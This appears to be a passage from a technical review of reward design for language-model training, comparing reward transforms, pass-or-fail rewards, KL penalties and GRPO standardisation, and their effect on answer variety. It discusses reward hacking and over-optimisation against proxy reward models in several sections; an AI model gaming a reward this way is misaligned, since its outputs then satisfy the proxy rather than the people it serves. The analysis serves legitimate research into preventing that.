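The main comparison covers seven other methods. Three (WARM, ODIN and score regularisation) change the reward model itself, and the other four reshape its scores. Win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length.

| Method | What it does | Win rate after one pass through the data | Win rate at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Nothing | 0.1% | 70.5% |
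| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | Learns length separately and leaves it out of the reward | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Score regularisation | Penalises large scores when training the reward model | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Mean and deviation | Subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clipping | Cuts scores off one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
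| Min-max | Rescales scores to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | Uses a reference at the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | Averages the sigmoid of centred scores | 70.8% | 69.4% |

After a full pass through the data, PAR comes first and most other methods have collapsed. But at each method's best checkpoint, meaning the saved version with the highest win rate on the test prompts, every win rate is between 69% and 72%, and the log-sigmoid is slightly ahead. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't raise peak quality. It gives developers more time to stop training before quality falls. A developer who checked quality often enough could get about the same result with raw scores.

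Min-max scaling came second even though it doesn't flatten the scores. Dividing every score by the range of scores has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the KL weight, beta, by that range. Since beta was just 0.005, much of the gain from these rewards may come from optimizing the model less strongly for reward, which would fit the improvement from a larger KL weight. Weaker optimization doesn't fully explain PAR's advantage, though, because PAR kept its win rate when Fu and colleagues trained for two passes through the data, while min-max scaling and WARM did not.

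Fu and colleagues also give two theoretical arguments for PAR. The first is that the variance of the total reward is at most 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. Their experiments set γ to 1, which makes this limit infinite, but a reward between 0 and 1 that is given once, at the end of an answer, still cannot have a variance above 1/4. The second is that the sigmoid gives the same average training update as a random yes-or-no verdict with the same probability of "yes", without the verdict's noise. This is a good reason to prefer the sigmoid to single random verdicts, but it doesn't show that the sigmoid is better than a cap or a log-sigmoid, which give different average updates.

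Fu and colleagues argue that bounded rewards stabilize PPO's critic, the network that predicts reward. Their training results fit this view, since the critic's errors were larger and less stable with unbounded rewards. When they switched to GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking even with raw scores, and PAR was only slightly better late in training.

They did not measure variety. The theoretical optimum at their KL weight of 0.005 would have little of it, because B and C differ by about 0.07 on the sigmoid, and dividing that gap by the KL weight and exponentiating multiplies C's odds against B by about 1.7 million. If models trained this way give varied answers, it is because training stopped well short of the optimum.

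### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

The economics-inspired transform of Maura-Rivero and colleagues builds on the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how satisfaction depends on the amount of a good. Besides diminishing returns, they require the gain from an extra unit to shrink towards zero as the amount grows and to be unlimited when there is none. A standard family of curves with these properties is

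U(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or log x when γ = 1

Here γ is a curvature setting and has nothing to do with the discount above. For a score r and a threshold t, the transformed reward is

U(r − t + 1) if r is above t, and k × (r − t) if it is not

The penalty factor k sets how steeply the reward falls below the threshold. The last condition requires unlimited gain at zero, but the formula uses a straight line there, so it only approximates that condition while meeting the others. Like the log-sigmoid, it has no lower bound.

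The reward levels off at 1 / (γ − 1) when γ is above 1. When γ is exactly 1, the reward is a logarithm and rises without limit. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried a small set of values on held-out data and chose γ = 1, k = 2 and t = 0, so their reward has no ceiling.

With a logarithm, the optimal odds are the base odds times (r − t + 1)^(1/beta). In the example, with the threshold at 1 and beta = 0.5, the factors for A, B and C are the squares of 2, 3 and 4. C rises to 36%, and the effective number stays at 3.6. At beta = 0.1 the factors are tenth powers, C takes 92%, and the effective number falls to 1.4. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained with a KL weight of 0.2, which would give C 67%. Their actual training would have flattened the rewards even less, because the helpfulness score stayed raw.

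The judge found no difference in harmlessness in 55% of comparisons, which the overall preference rates don't show, and preferred the transformed version in 75% of the rest. For the model trained without the steeper penalty below the threshold, ties rose to 82%, which fits the finding that this model dodged questions.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not measure variety either, though their sample outputs hint at a difference. The model trained on untransformed scores added nearly the same medical disclaimer to answers about food and culture, surge protectors and hot dog toppings. The model trained with the transform answered the same prompts without it. These few selected examples illustrate sameness across prompts and don't show how much answers to a single prompt differ.

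### Clipping for stability

Developers were clipping rewards long before anyone proposed flattening them to mark answers as good enough. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe the standard version, which comes from earlier reinforcement learning research:

clipped reward = clip((r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ)

The function clips values to the range from −δ to δ. The mean and standard deviation come from the rewards seen in training. The limits are symmetric to stop extreme values in either direction from destabilising PPO.

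In the sea-poem example, a tight clip can look like a threshold at first, but its limits move as the model changes. With δ = 0.3 and the base model's mean of 0.8 and standard deviation of 2.3, A to D all reach the upper limit and E reaches the lower one. Once the model stops producing E and gives A to D in their base proportions, the mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation 0.7. A is then at the lower limit and B and C are at the upper one, so training makes A, the most common acceptable answer, less likely. A real batch mixes many prompts, and a running average moves more slowly, but the limits still rise as scores improve. This probably explains why clipping failed so badly in Fu and colleagues' comparison.

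Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several clipping ranges and looked for what they call pattern collapse, in which the model falls into fixed habits that score well with the reward model. Collapsed models gave longer answers with lower perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable to the model that wrote it. Training was steadier with clipping than with plain PPO. Looser clipping led to larger changes and higher rewards later in training, but not to better human ratings. Even with a clipping range of δ = 0.3, length, KL divergence and perplexity kept drifting, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that longer training would also end in collapse.

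They got lasting stability only after adding a KL penalty or a bonus for less predictable word choices. They recommended the KL penalty, because the bonus was very sensitive to its settings and had no clear advantage. Their final recipe combines normalised and clipped rewards with a KL penalty and several other changes. When human raters compared English answers to harmful prompts, they preferred the model trained with this recipe 62% of the time and the starting model 5% of the time, but this doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. The closest they came to measuring variety was perplexity, which describes how predictable the text is. It doesn't show how much several answers to one prompt differ, so a model could write four surprising but nearly identical poems and still have high perplexity.

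Image model developers have used a one-sided version. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) subtracts a running average from the reward, divides the result by its running 90th percentile, and cuts it off at 1 with no lower limit. This works like a cap, giving no extra credit to roughly the best tenth of recent images, but the score needed to reach the cap rises as the images improve. The stated purposes are stability and easier tuning.

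### Stopping at a measured score

A developer could instead measure the reward score beyond which further gains lower real quality, and train only up to that score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this score the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They looked for proxy points in a small setting, where GPT-2 predicted the next line of everyday conversations. One reward score measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched, for instance a question answered with information.

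They first trained the model with PPO on each of two reward scores separately, without a KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score. Each time, the evaluation score rose with the reward and then fell, and they called the reward value at its peak the proxy point. They then plotted the evaluation score against both reward scores and fitted a surface to the results. The surface did not peak where both rewards were at their proxy points, because the two scores are correlated and raising one changes how far the other remains useful. A developer using several reward scores therefore can't set each threshold separately.

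Moskovitz and colleagues used the proxy points as constraints in training. In one version, instead of maximizing the scores, the model stays as close as possible to its starting point, on condition that each average score reaches its proxy point. Each score has its own weight, a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the average is below the proxy point and falls while it is above. If the proxy point is only a minimum, the weight can drop to zero, and training on the other score may then pull this one past its proxy point. A stricter version requires the average to equal the proxy point, so training pulls the score back after an overshoot. The constraints kept each score in its useful range and improved the evaluation score.

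These thresholds apply to the average over many answers, while a cap applies to each answer separately. The policy that stays closest to the base model while reaching a given average score has the same exponential form as in ordinary RLHF, with beta equal to one over the learned weight. The constraint therefore sets beta and doesn't flatten the reward. In the example, reaching an average of 2.6 takes a beta of about 2, which puts C at 29% and E at 6%. The cap at 2 reaches the same average with C at 17% and almost no E. A constraint on the average allows some bad answers if excellent ones offset them.

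The evaluation score was an average of several measures of the quality and diversity of the wording, so a loss of diversity could have lowered the score and moved the proxy points. But because the average combines diversity with quality, it can't show how much variety the constraints preserved.

The method also needs a trustworthy evaluation to find the thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues first found them using many training runs, then developed a search that adjusts them during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method as a baseline with one learned reward model. It repeated the search for the proxy point several times and used the most conservative result, possibly because the estimate varied between runs.

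### Percentiles and ranks

A percentile reward removes the arbitrary scale of the scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) defines an answer's reward as the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the base model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

This even spread makes the constant Z in the optimal formula easy to calculate. Z is the average of exp(reward / beta) over the base model's answers, which for a uniform distribution is

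Z = beta × (exp(1/beta) − 1)

With raw scores, a few rare but very high values dominate the average that defines Z. Matrenok and colleagues show that if the scores follow a standard normal distribution, a reasonable estimate of Z at beta = 0.1 would take about 10^40 samples. Once Z is known, the optimum gives the exact target value of beta × log(new probability / base probability) for any single answer. Training then becomes ordinary regression towards those values and can use stored answers instead of newly generated ones.

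The percentile reward keeps rising until it reaches its upper limit. At beta = 0.1, the optimum puts 63% of the probability on the tenth of base answers that score highest. The optimum is also equally far from the base model on every prompt, with a KL divergence of 1.30 at that beta, whether the base model's answers are mostly bad or all excellent. The log-sigmoid, by contrast, leaves prompts alone where the base model already answers well. A percentile reward is therefore not satisficing in Simon's sense, because no level of quality counts as enough. The formula for Z would also allow a reward that is a different function of the percentile, such as one that is flat above a chosen percentile, but Matrenok and colleagues' basic method uses a linear one.

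Percentiles also discard how bad an answer is. E makes up 40% of the base model's answers in the example, so its reward is 0.4. The reward would still be 0.4 if E's score were −200. E keeps 22% of the probability at beta = 0.5, the most in the table, and 0.6% at beta = 0.1.

Matrenok and colleagues compared their method with three others that learn from pairs of answers, training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with each method in more than 200 settings. On LeetCode programming problems, their model's answers passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for the best of the other methods and 20.9% for the starting model. Their main results are reward scores, AlpacaEval and LeetCode, none of which measures variety.

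Other methods rank answers by direct comparison. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model judge pick the better of two answers and uses each answer's number of wins as its reward. In one version, the sampled answers to a prompt compete with each other. Eight answers produce 28 wins in total, so the average reward is 3.5 however good the answers are, and some answers must lose. The paper also requires the gap between two rewards to be proportional to the gap in quality, which is the opposite of giving all good answers the same reward.

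In the other version, each answer competes against a fixed set of reference answers, called anchors, from a separate model. An answer that beats every anchor gets the maximum reward however good it is, so the reward can saturate as the model improves. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, this version scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% when the judge's own probabilities were the reward. Adding more anchors helped less and less, and with 256 of them the results levelled off or fell slightly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that such large sets contain too many similar answers. Their main results are benchmark scores for quality and don't measure how varied the trained model's answers are.

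*RankBuffer* (2026) prevents saturation deliberately. It keeps an ordered list of earlier answers for each prompt, places each new answer on the list, and then ranks any answers that land in the same gap. When an answer beats everything on the list, it joins the list as the new top. Rewards are evenly spaced from −1 for the worst of a group to 1 for the best:

reward = −1 + 2q / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of answers in the group and q is the answer's position, counting from 0 for the worst. Eight equally good poems would still get eight different rewards, and the judge's slightest preferences would determine their order. By the end of training, 82% of the answers in the top tenth of the lists had entered by beating every earlier answer, so the standard rose as the model improved.

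*RankBuffer* treats tied scores as a fault because, when a judge scores answers one at a time, the scores for a group often bunch together and give little training signal. If the judge can't detect real differences between the answers, ranking recovers them, but if the answers are about equally good, the ties are correct and ranking forces an unjustified preference.

The paper tested this with one variant, which skipped the second ranking step and gave all answers in the same gap the same reward. The average score over four benchmarks fell from 57.3 to 54.3, so the finer distinctions did raise measured quality. However, the same model was the judge in training and on all four benchmarks, so some of the difference could reflect that model's biases. The benchmarks don't measure how much the forced ranking reduced variety.

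## Pass-or-fail rewards and the filtered distribution they ideally produce

A pass-or-fail reward gives 1 to an acceptable answer and 0 to any other. It is the simplest way to stop rewarding improvement beyond "good enough". Unlike a sum, a poem needs a person or a judge model to decide whether it passes, and some of their verdicts will be wrong. If we take the verdicts as given, the sea-poem example has a base pass rate of 0.6, because A to D pass and E fails.

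### Every mix of acceptable answers scores 1

Without a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward, which for a 0-or-1 reward is the pass rate. A model that always writes the same A poem has a pass rate of 1, as does one that always writes C or one that writes only A, B, C and D, equally often. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that whenever at least two answers pass, infinitely many distributions reach the maximum. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the same result and note that once all of a model's probability is on passing answers, the objective gives no signal for moving from one mix to another.

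Training on raw scores without a penalty would lead to a model that writes only C. The pass-or-fail reward removes the incentive to prefer C but adds no incentive for variety, so the final mix of answers depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

If every update were exact, answers A to D would keep their original proportions to one another. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives the best single update for a model that is rewarded for its answers but penalized for moving away from its current state. That update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor. Starting from the base model, it might multiply A to D by 1.5, giving 45%, 22.5%, 15% and 7.5%, and cut E from 40% to 10%. Repeating it would remove E. Real training estimates each update from a handful of sampled answers, and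 the resulting noise lets the proportions drift.

### What the KL penalty selects

Distributions with the same pass rate can differ in their KL divergence from the base model, and the KL penalty favors the one with the lowest divergence. The table compares four models that always pass. KL divergence is in nats (measured with natural logarithms), and the last two columns give the pass rate minus beta times the divergence.

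| What the model writes | Pass rate | KL from base | Objective at beta = 0.1 | Objective at beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 25%, C 17%, D 8% | 1 | 0.51 | 0.949 | 0.995 |
| A, B, C and D 25% each | 1 | 0.71 | 0.929 | 0.993 |
| Always A | 1 | 1.20 | 0.880 | 0.988 |
| Always C | 1 | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The top row is the filtered distribution, which is the base model with E removed and the rest rescaled. Dymetman's proof that it always comes first takes one line of algebra. For an acceptable answer, the base probability equals the base pass rate times the filtered probability. So for any model that always passes,

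KL from base = KL from the filtered distribution − log(base pass rate)

The last term is 0.51 for every row, so the divergence from the base model is smallest when the divergence from the filtered distribution is zero. "Always A" diverges from the base model by log 2 ≈ 0.69 more than the filtered distribution does, because the filtered distribution gives A only half of the probability.

As with the cap at 2, acceptable answers at the exact optimum keep the same relative proportions as in the base model for every beta above zero. Beta only determines the share of failing answers, which approaches 0 as beta does.

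However, the tie-break weakens as beta falls. The filtered distribution beats "always A" by 0.07 at beta = 0.1 but by only 0.007 at beta = 0.01. At beta = 0, which some recent training recipes use, the tie-break disappears.

### How beta sets the pass rate

With only two reward values, the optimum has simple formulas. Dymetman gives three, which link beta, the base pass rate a, the target pass rate t and the KL cost:

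t = a × exp(1/beta) / (1 − a + a × exp(1/beta))

1/beta = log(t / (1 − t)) + log((1 − a) / a)

KL cost = t × log(t / a) + (1 − t) × log((1 − t) / (1 − a))

The formula for t means that training multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/beta). In the example, the base odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. At beta = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, so the odds become 11 to 1 and the pass rate rises to 0.917.

| Beta | Target pass rate | KL cost in nats |
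|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.26 |
| 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | approaching 0.51 |

Under a pass-or-fail reward, the trained model's KL divergence from the original model is at most −log a, where a is the original model's probability of giving an acceptable answer. Here a = 0.6, so the limit is 0.51 nats, reached when all unacceptable answers are filtered out. Training on raw scores at beta = 0.5 produces a KL divergence about three times that limit, mostly by shifting probability among the acceptable answers.

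The same value of beta has different effects under different reward designs. At beta = 0.5, the pass-or-fail reward leaves E with 8%, far more than the cap at 2 does, only because E is one point below a pass but four points below the cap. At beta = 0.125, the pass-or-fail reward produces exactly the same distribution as the cap does at beta = 0.5.

The same beta also has different effects on different prompts. In Dymetman's illustration, a target pass rate of 90% requires a beta of 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the base model already passes 90% of the time, the right beta is infinite, meaning no training. A single beta of 0.5 would raise a prompt with a 1% base pass rate only to 7%, and one with a 95% base pass rate to 99%. Dymetman suggests choosing the target pass rate instead, estimating the base pass rate from a batch of the base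 model's answers, and calculating beta from the two.

### The base model's proportions, not an even spread

A makes up 50% of the filtered distribution and D makes up 8%, because the base model wrote A six times as often as D. The effective number of answers is 3.3, the same as for the base model's acceptable answers. If the base model had instead written C 57% of the time and A, B and D 1% each, the filtered distribution would be 95% C, and the effective number would be 1.3. Perfect training on a pass-or-fail reward would leave that model almost as repetitive as before. This matters in practice because the base model has normally been through instruction training, and the filter preserves any narrowing that training caused.

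The threshold also affects the mix. If the pass mark in the example rose from 1 to 2.5, A would fail, and the filtered distribution would be 50% B, 33% C and 17% D. The average score would rise from 2.6 to 3.25, the effective number would fall from 3.3 to 2.7, and the KL divergence from the unfiltered distribution would rise from 0.51 to 1.20 nats.

Lochab and colleagues argue for a different target, an even spread over all correct answers, partly because it is more robust if an adversary can choose some correct answers to stop working. If the adversary removes one kind of poem, the filtered distribution can lose half of its acceptable answers, because A makes up half, while an even spread loses a quarter. They also show that adding a small entropy bonus to the pass-or-fail reward makes the even spread the unique optimum.

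An even spread, though, depends on how one groups the answers. Splitting C into three sub-kinds would raise its share from a quarter to a half, but would not change the filtered distribution. An even spread over individual texts would make a natural poem no likelier than any strange one that passed. Counting is easier in mathematics, where Lochab and colleagues, in their theory, count solutions with the same reasoning strategy as one answer.

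An even spread also needs an extra term in the objective, since the reward is the same for any mix of correct answers. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven spread among correct answers, which they implement by shifting part of the training signal towards correct answers to which the model currently gives low probability. They tested three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with GRPO without a KL penalty, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts rose by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, while accuracy on a single attempt changed by between −2.0 and +0.2 points. Correct solutions to the same problem also shared fewer equations.

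### Why a network may miss the target

The optimum is a statement about all possible distributions, and a network can represent only some of them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To reproduce the filtered distribution, it would have to choose each token according to this rule:

filtered probability of next token = base probability × (pass rate if it is added / pass rate so far)

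Suppose the base model starts half of its poems with one opening line and half with another, and that 90% of the poems with the first opening pass, against 10% of the others. The filtered distribution uses the first opening 90% of the time. A network that learns only to avoid bad endings would still use each opening half the time. To match the filtered distribution, the network must weight each possible next token by how likely the poem is to pass if it continues with that token.

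Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that if P is not equal to NP, there are base models and pass-or-fail checks, both quick to compute, whose filtered distribution no quick token-by-token model can match exactly. Their proof uses a base model that writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a checker that tests the solution. A model that matched the filtered distribution would only ever write solvable puzzles, so its probabilities could be used to tell quickly which puzzles have solutions, which the assumption rules out. This worst case, built for the proof, shows that an exact match isn't always possible, but not how closely a large network could approximate the filtered distribution of acceptable poems.

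Dymetman, who is also an author of the paper by Kim and colleagues, contrasts this difficulty with how easily a network can learn to give one fixed answer. It needs only to learn the right next token at each position, which a lookup table could do. Repeating one passing answer gives a pass rate of 1, as the filtered distribution does, but is much easier to learn. If no available network matches the filtered distribution, training must settle on an imperfect one, and with a small beta that choice depends mostly on the pass rate.

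In the sea-poem example, suppose the most varied network available keeps A to D in their base proportions but passes only 97% of the time, while another writes A almost every time and passes 99.9% of the time. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.39 and 1.20 nats. The repetitive network's pass rate is 0.029 higher and its KL divergence is 0.81 nats higher, so it has the higher objective whenever beta is below 0.029 / 0.81, or about 0.036. That threshold is well inside the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1. Below it, a difference of 3 points in the pass rate, which a reader would barely notice, is enough to favor the repetitive network over the varied one.

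### The bigram experiment

Dymetman tested the argument on a model small enough to compute every probability and update exactly, without sampling. Each answer is three tokens long, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible answers. An answer passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27. The base model's answers pass about 35% of the time. The model being trained is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It chooses the last token without access to the first, so it can't represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman maximised the KL-penalised objective at a range of betas.

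| Beta | Entropy | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, with the rest spread over about 19 answers |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 at 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

As beta fell, the pass rate rose to nearly 1 and the entropy dropped from about 3.1, near the base model's, to 0.04. The filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0. The effective number of answers therefore fell from about 22 to barely more than one, compared with about seven for the ideal filtered distribution. The pattern was the same with eight different random base models.

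Dymetman also looked for the bigram model closest to the filtered distribution. The best one found was 0.37 away in total variation distance (the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal), while the model trained at small beta ended up about 0.67 away. Forward KL, which grows when a model gives too little probability to answers in the target distribution, was 1.0 for the best bigram model and 6.3 for the trained model. These comparisons make the training look worse than it was, because the bigram model with the best forward KL passes only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base model. It keeps variety mainly by continuing to give wrong answers, so few developers would choose it.

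The network's limits explain only part of the collapse. A bigram model can pass every time with up to three different answers, such as 000, 111 and 222, because it can copy the previous token. Dividing the probability among those three in their base proportions gives a smaller KL divergence than putting all of it on 000, so the three-way split has the higher objective at every beta above zero. The fall from seven effective answers to three was therefore unavoidable for a bigram model that always passes, but the further fall to one happened because the optimisation got stuck at a worse solution.

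In Dymetman's last variant, the network can see both earlier tokens, so it can represent the filtered distribution exactly. Training from the base model at a small beta still collapsed, because the early pull towards a higher pass rate was so strong that the model reached a single answer before it came near the filtered distribution. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate beta reduced the collapse substantially. Lowering beta in stages may therefore be safer than setting it low from the beginning, although the evidence so far is one model with 27 possible answers.

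### Training towards the filtered distribution directly

Optimising the KL-penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL between the model and the target at that beta. Reverse KL is an average over the model's own answers, so it penalises answers that the target rarely gives and hardly penalises leaving out some of the target's answers. Forward KL is an average over the target's answers and penalises omissions. Measured against the filtered distribution, "always A" has a reverse KL of 0.69 and an infinite forward KL, since it never writes B, C or D. The untrained base model has a forward KL of 0.51 and an infinite reverse KL because it sometimes writes E. Real networks never give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so their reverse KL from the filtered distribution is always infinite. Dymetman concludes that training can't aim at the filtered distribution itself through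 reverse KL, only at the smoother targets with beta above zero.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a paper on which Dymetman is again an author, use a family of alpha-divergences that runs between the two. At alpha = 0 it equals forward KL, and as alpha approaches 1 it approaches reverse KL. Their method, alpha-DPG, replaces the pass-or-fail reward with

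reward = min((filtered probability / current probability)^(1 − alpha) − 1, 10)

An answer's filtered probability is its base probability divided by an estimate of the base pass rate, or 0 if the answer fails. Four sampled answers per problem were enough to estimate this rate, and 128 gave no clear improvement. The limit of 10 keeps rare answers with huge ratios from destabilising training at small alpha.

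Suppose training on the sea poem has drifted until A makes up 70% of the answers and C 5%, when their filtered shares are 50% and 17%. At alpha = 0, A's reward is −0.29 and C's is 2.33, so training pushes the mix back toward the filtered shares. At alpha = 0.5 the rewards are −0.15 and 0.83. At 0.999 both are within 0.002 of zero while E's is −1, so the reward is almost plain pass-or-fail. A higher alpha therefore corrects the proportions less strongly. At alpha = 0 the method has the same goal as the much simpler method of drawing answers from the base model, discarding the failures and fine-tuning on the rest.

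Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method only on writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write such proofs and used about 10,000 solvable problems, holding back 200 for testing. After training for 200 steps per run, they generated 256 attempts per test problem and measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of the 256 did. They measured variety by the entropy of the lemmas (previously proved results) that the proofs used.

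| Training | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 256 | Entropy of lemmas used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, beta = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct answers | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| Alpha-DPG, alpha = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| Alpha-DPG, alpha = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
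| Alpha-DPG, alpha = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 2.59 |

Training with GRPO and no penalty made the model more accurate and its proofs less varied. Its lemma entropy fell from 4.14 to 2.60, equivalent to a drop from about 63 equally common lemmas to 13, and it failed on some problems that the base model could solve given enough attempts. On one problem, all 16 of its sampled proofs were identical. As alpha increased, accuracy rose and variety fell fairly smoothly. An alpha near 1 gave results close to GRPO's, and the model with an alpha of 0.25 solved the most problems in 256 attempts.

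Alpha-DPG's advantage over existing methods is smaller than the comparison with plain GRPO suggests. GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty of 0.1 came within 1.3 points of alpha-DPG at an alpha of 0.25 on single attempts and within 1.5 points, or three problems, on 256 attempts, with slightly more varied lemmas. The bonus for unlikely answers gave nearly the same accuracy and coverage as an alpha of 0.9, with a lower lemma entropy. On this evidence, the advantage of the alpha-divergences is that one adjustable setting covers the whole range.

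None of the models came close to the filtered distribution, which would succeed on every attempt at any problem the base model can solve. At beta = 0.1, Dymetman's formula multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000, which would raise a 1% success rate to 99.6%. The measured average success rate rose only from 55% to 61%. The test problems were not in the training set and training was short, so the model probably kept much of its variety because training had changed it little.

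The lemma counts also cover all 256 attempts, including failed ones. Huang and colleagues show that a model's total entropy is the entropy of passing versus failing, plus the entropies of the passing answers and the failing answers, each weighted by how often that group occurs. In their experiments, the entropy of wrong answers was usually several times that of correct ones. A model's total entropy can therefore fall because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its correct answers are as varied as before.

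Huang and colleagues apply the same split to the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty gives the filtered distribution a penalty of 0.51 nats for removing E, even though removing E is the purpose of training. Their conditional KL penalty compares only the mix of passing answers with the base model's mix. This penalty is zero for the filtered distribution and 0.69 for "always A", so the filtered distribution is the exact optimum at any penalty weight above zero, instead of only in the limit. In training, they measure how much each correct answer in a sampled group has gained in log-probability relative to the base model, and penalise those that gained more than the group's average. The method needs at least two correct answers in a group.

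They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO on the MATH dataset of competition problems. A conditional penalty with weight 1 kept correct answers about as varied as an ordinary penalty with weight 0.3 did, with consistently higher accuracy over 20 passes through the data. On harder competition problems, models trained without any penalty did badly, and models trained with the conditional penalty were more likely to find a correct answer over several attempts than those trained with the ordinary one.

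*The Choice of Divergence* (2025), from a separate group, also covers training on checkable answers and reports a similar effect from changing the divergence. A reverse-KL objective produced a single style of solution, while a forward-KL objective produced several.

These training results all come from mathematics, where solutions can be checked by a program or against a known answer, and where variety matters mainly because it raises the chance that one of many attempts succeeds. Kim and colleagues come closer to open-ended writing with a task that asks for a happy ending to a story with an unhappy opening. Redrawing from the base model until an answer passes would give exactly the filtered distribution, but it takes 1/a attempts on average, which is fewer than two for the sea poem and 100 when the pass rate is 1%. They therefore use forward KL to train a network towards the filtered distribution,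 then redraw from that network. Every answer they return passes the check, the distribution stays close to the filtered one, and far fewer attempts fail. Prompting the model to meet the requirement preserved less of the variety. Unlike training on a reward, their method has to run the check every time someone asks for a story.

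## What batch standardisation does to a flattened reward

The optimal distributions worked out so far apply when training uses the reward as written. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the most widely used training algorithms, rescales the rewards first. This undoes most of the flattening in a log-sigmoid or a sigmoid once a prompt's answers are all good. Rewards that tie exactly, such as those from a hard cap or a pass-or-fail verdict, stay tied.

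### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

PPO judges each answer against the prediction of its critic, which is usually about as large as the language model itself. DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in 2024, for mathematical reasoning, as a way to do without the critic. As Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and compares each one with the rest:

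advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. It also limits how far a single update can move the model and usually adds a KL penalty.

Subtracting the mean does no harm to a flattened reward. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves for its forecasting rewards that the subtraction keeps the direction of the average update and only scales it by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, removes the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward in a group by 1,000, or by a thousandth, leaves the advantages unchanged. A log-sigmoid protects variety by making the differences between good answers small, and the division makes them large again.

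Older PPO pipelines also rescaled rewards. The recipe Zheng and colleagues described divides them by a running standard deviation over many prompts, so every prompt has the same divisor at any moment. This is close to changing beta, and prompts whose answers are all good still get smaller updates than prompts with failures. GRPO removes that difference by giving each prompt its own divisor. Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid transform with PPO, so their results don't show how it behaves under GRPO.

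### A nearly flat reward becomes steep again

Suppose four answers score 2, 3, 4 and 5 points above the reference. Judges would prefer even the lowest-scoring answer to the reference 88% of the time.

| Step | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the reference | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Log-sigmoid reward | −0.127 | −0.049 | −0.018 | −0.007 |
| After subtracting the group mean | −0.077 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
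| After dividing by the standard deviation | −1.64 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Raw scores, standardised the same way | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The standard deviation is only 0.047, so dividing by it multiplies every difference by about 21. The gap between the best and worst answers becomes 2.56, almost the same as the 2.68 that raw scores would give. The curve still brings the top two answers closer together, 0.24 apart instead of 0.89. But the worst answer gets −1.64, nearly the −1.73 that a failing answer would get under pass/fail scoring if the other three passed.

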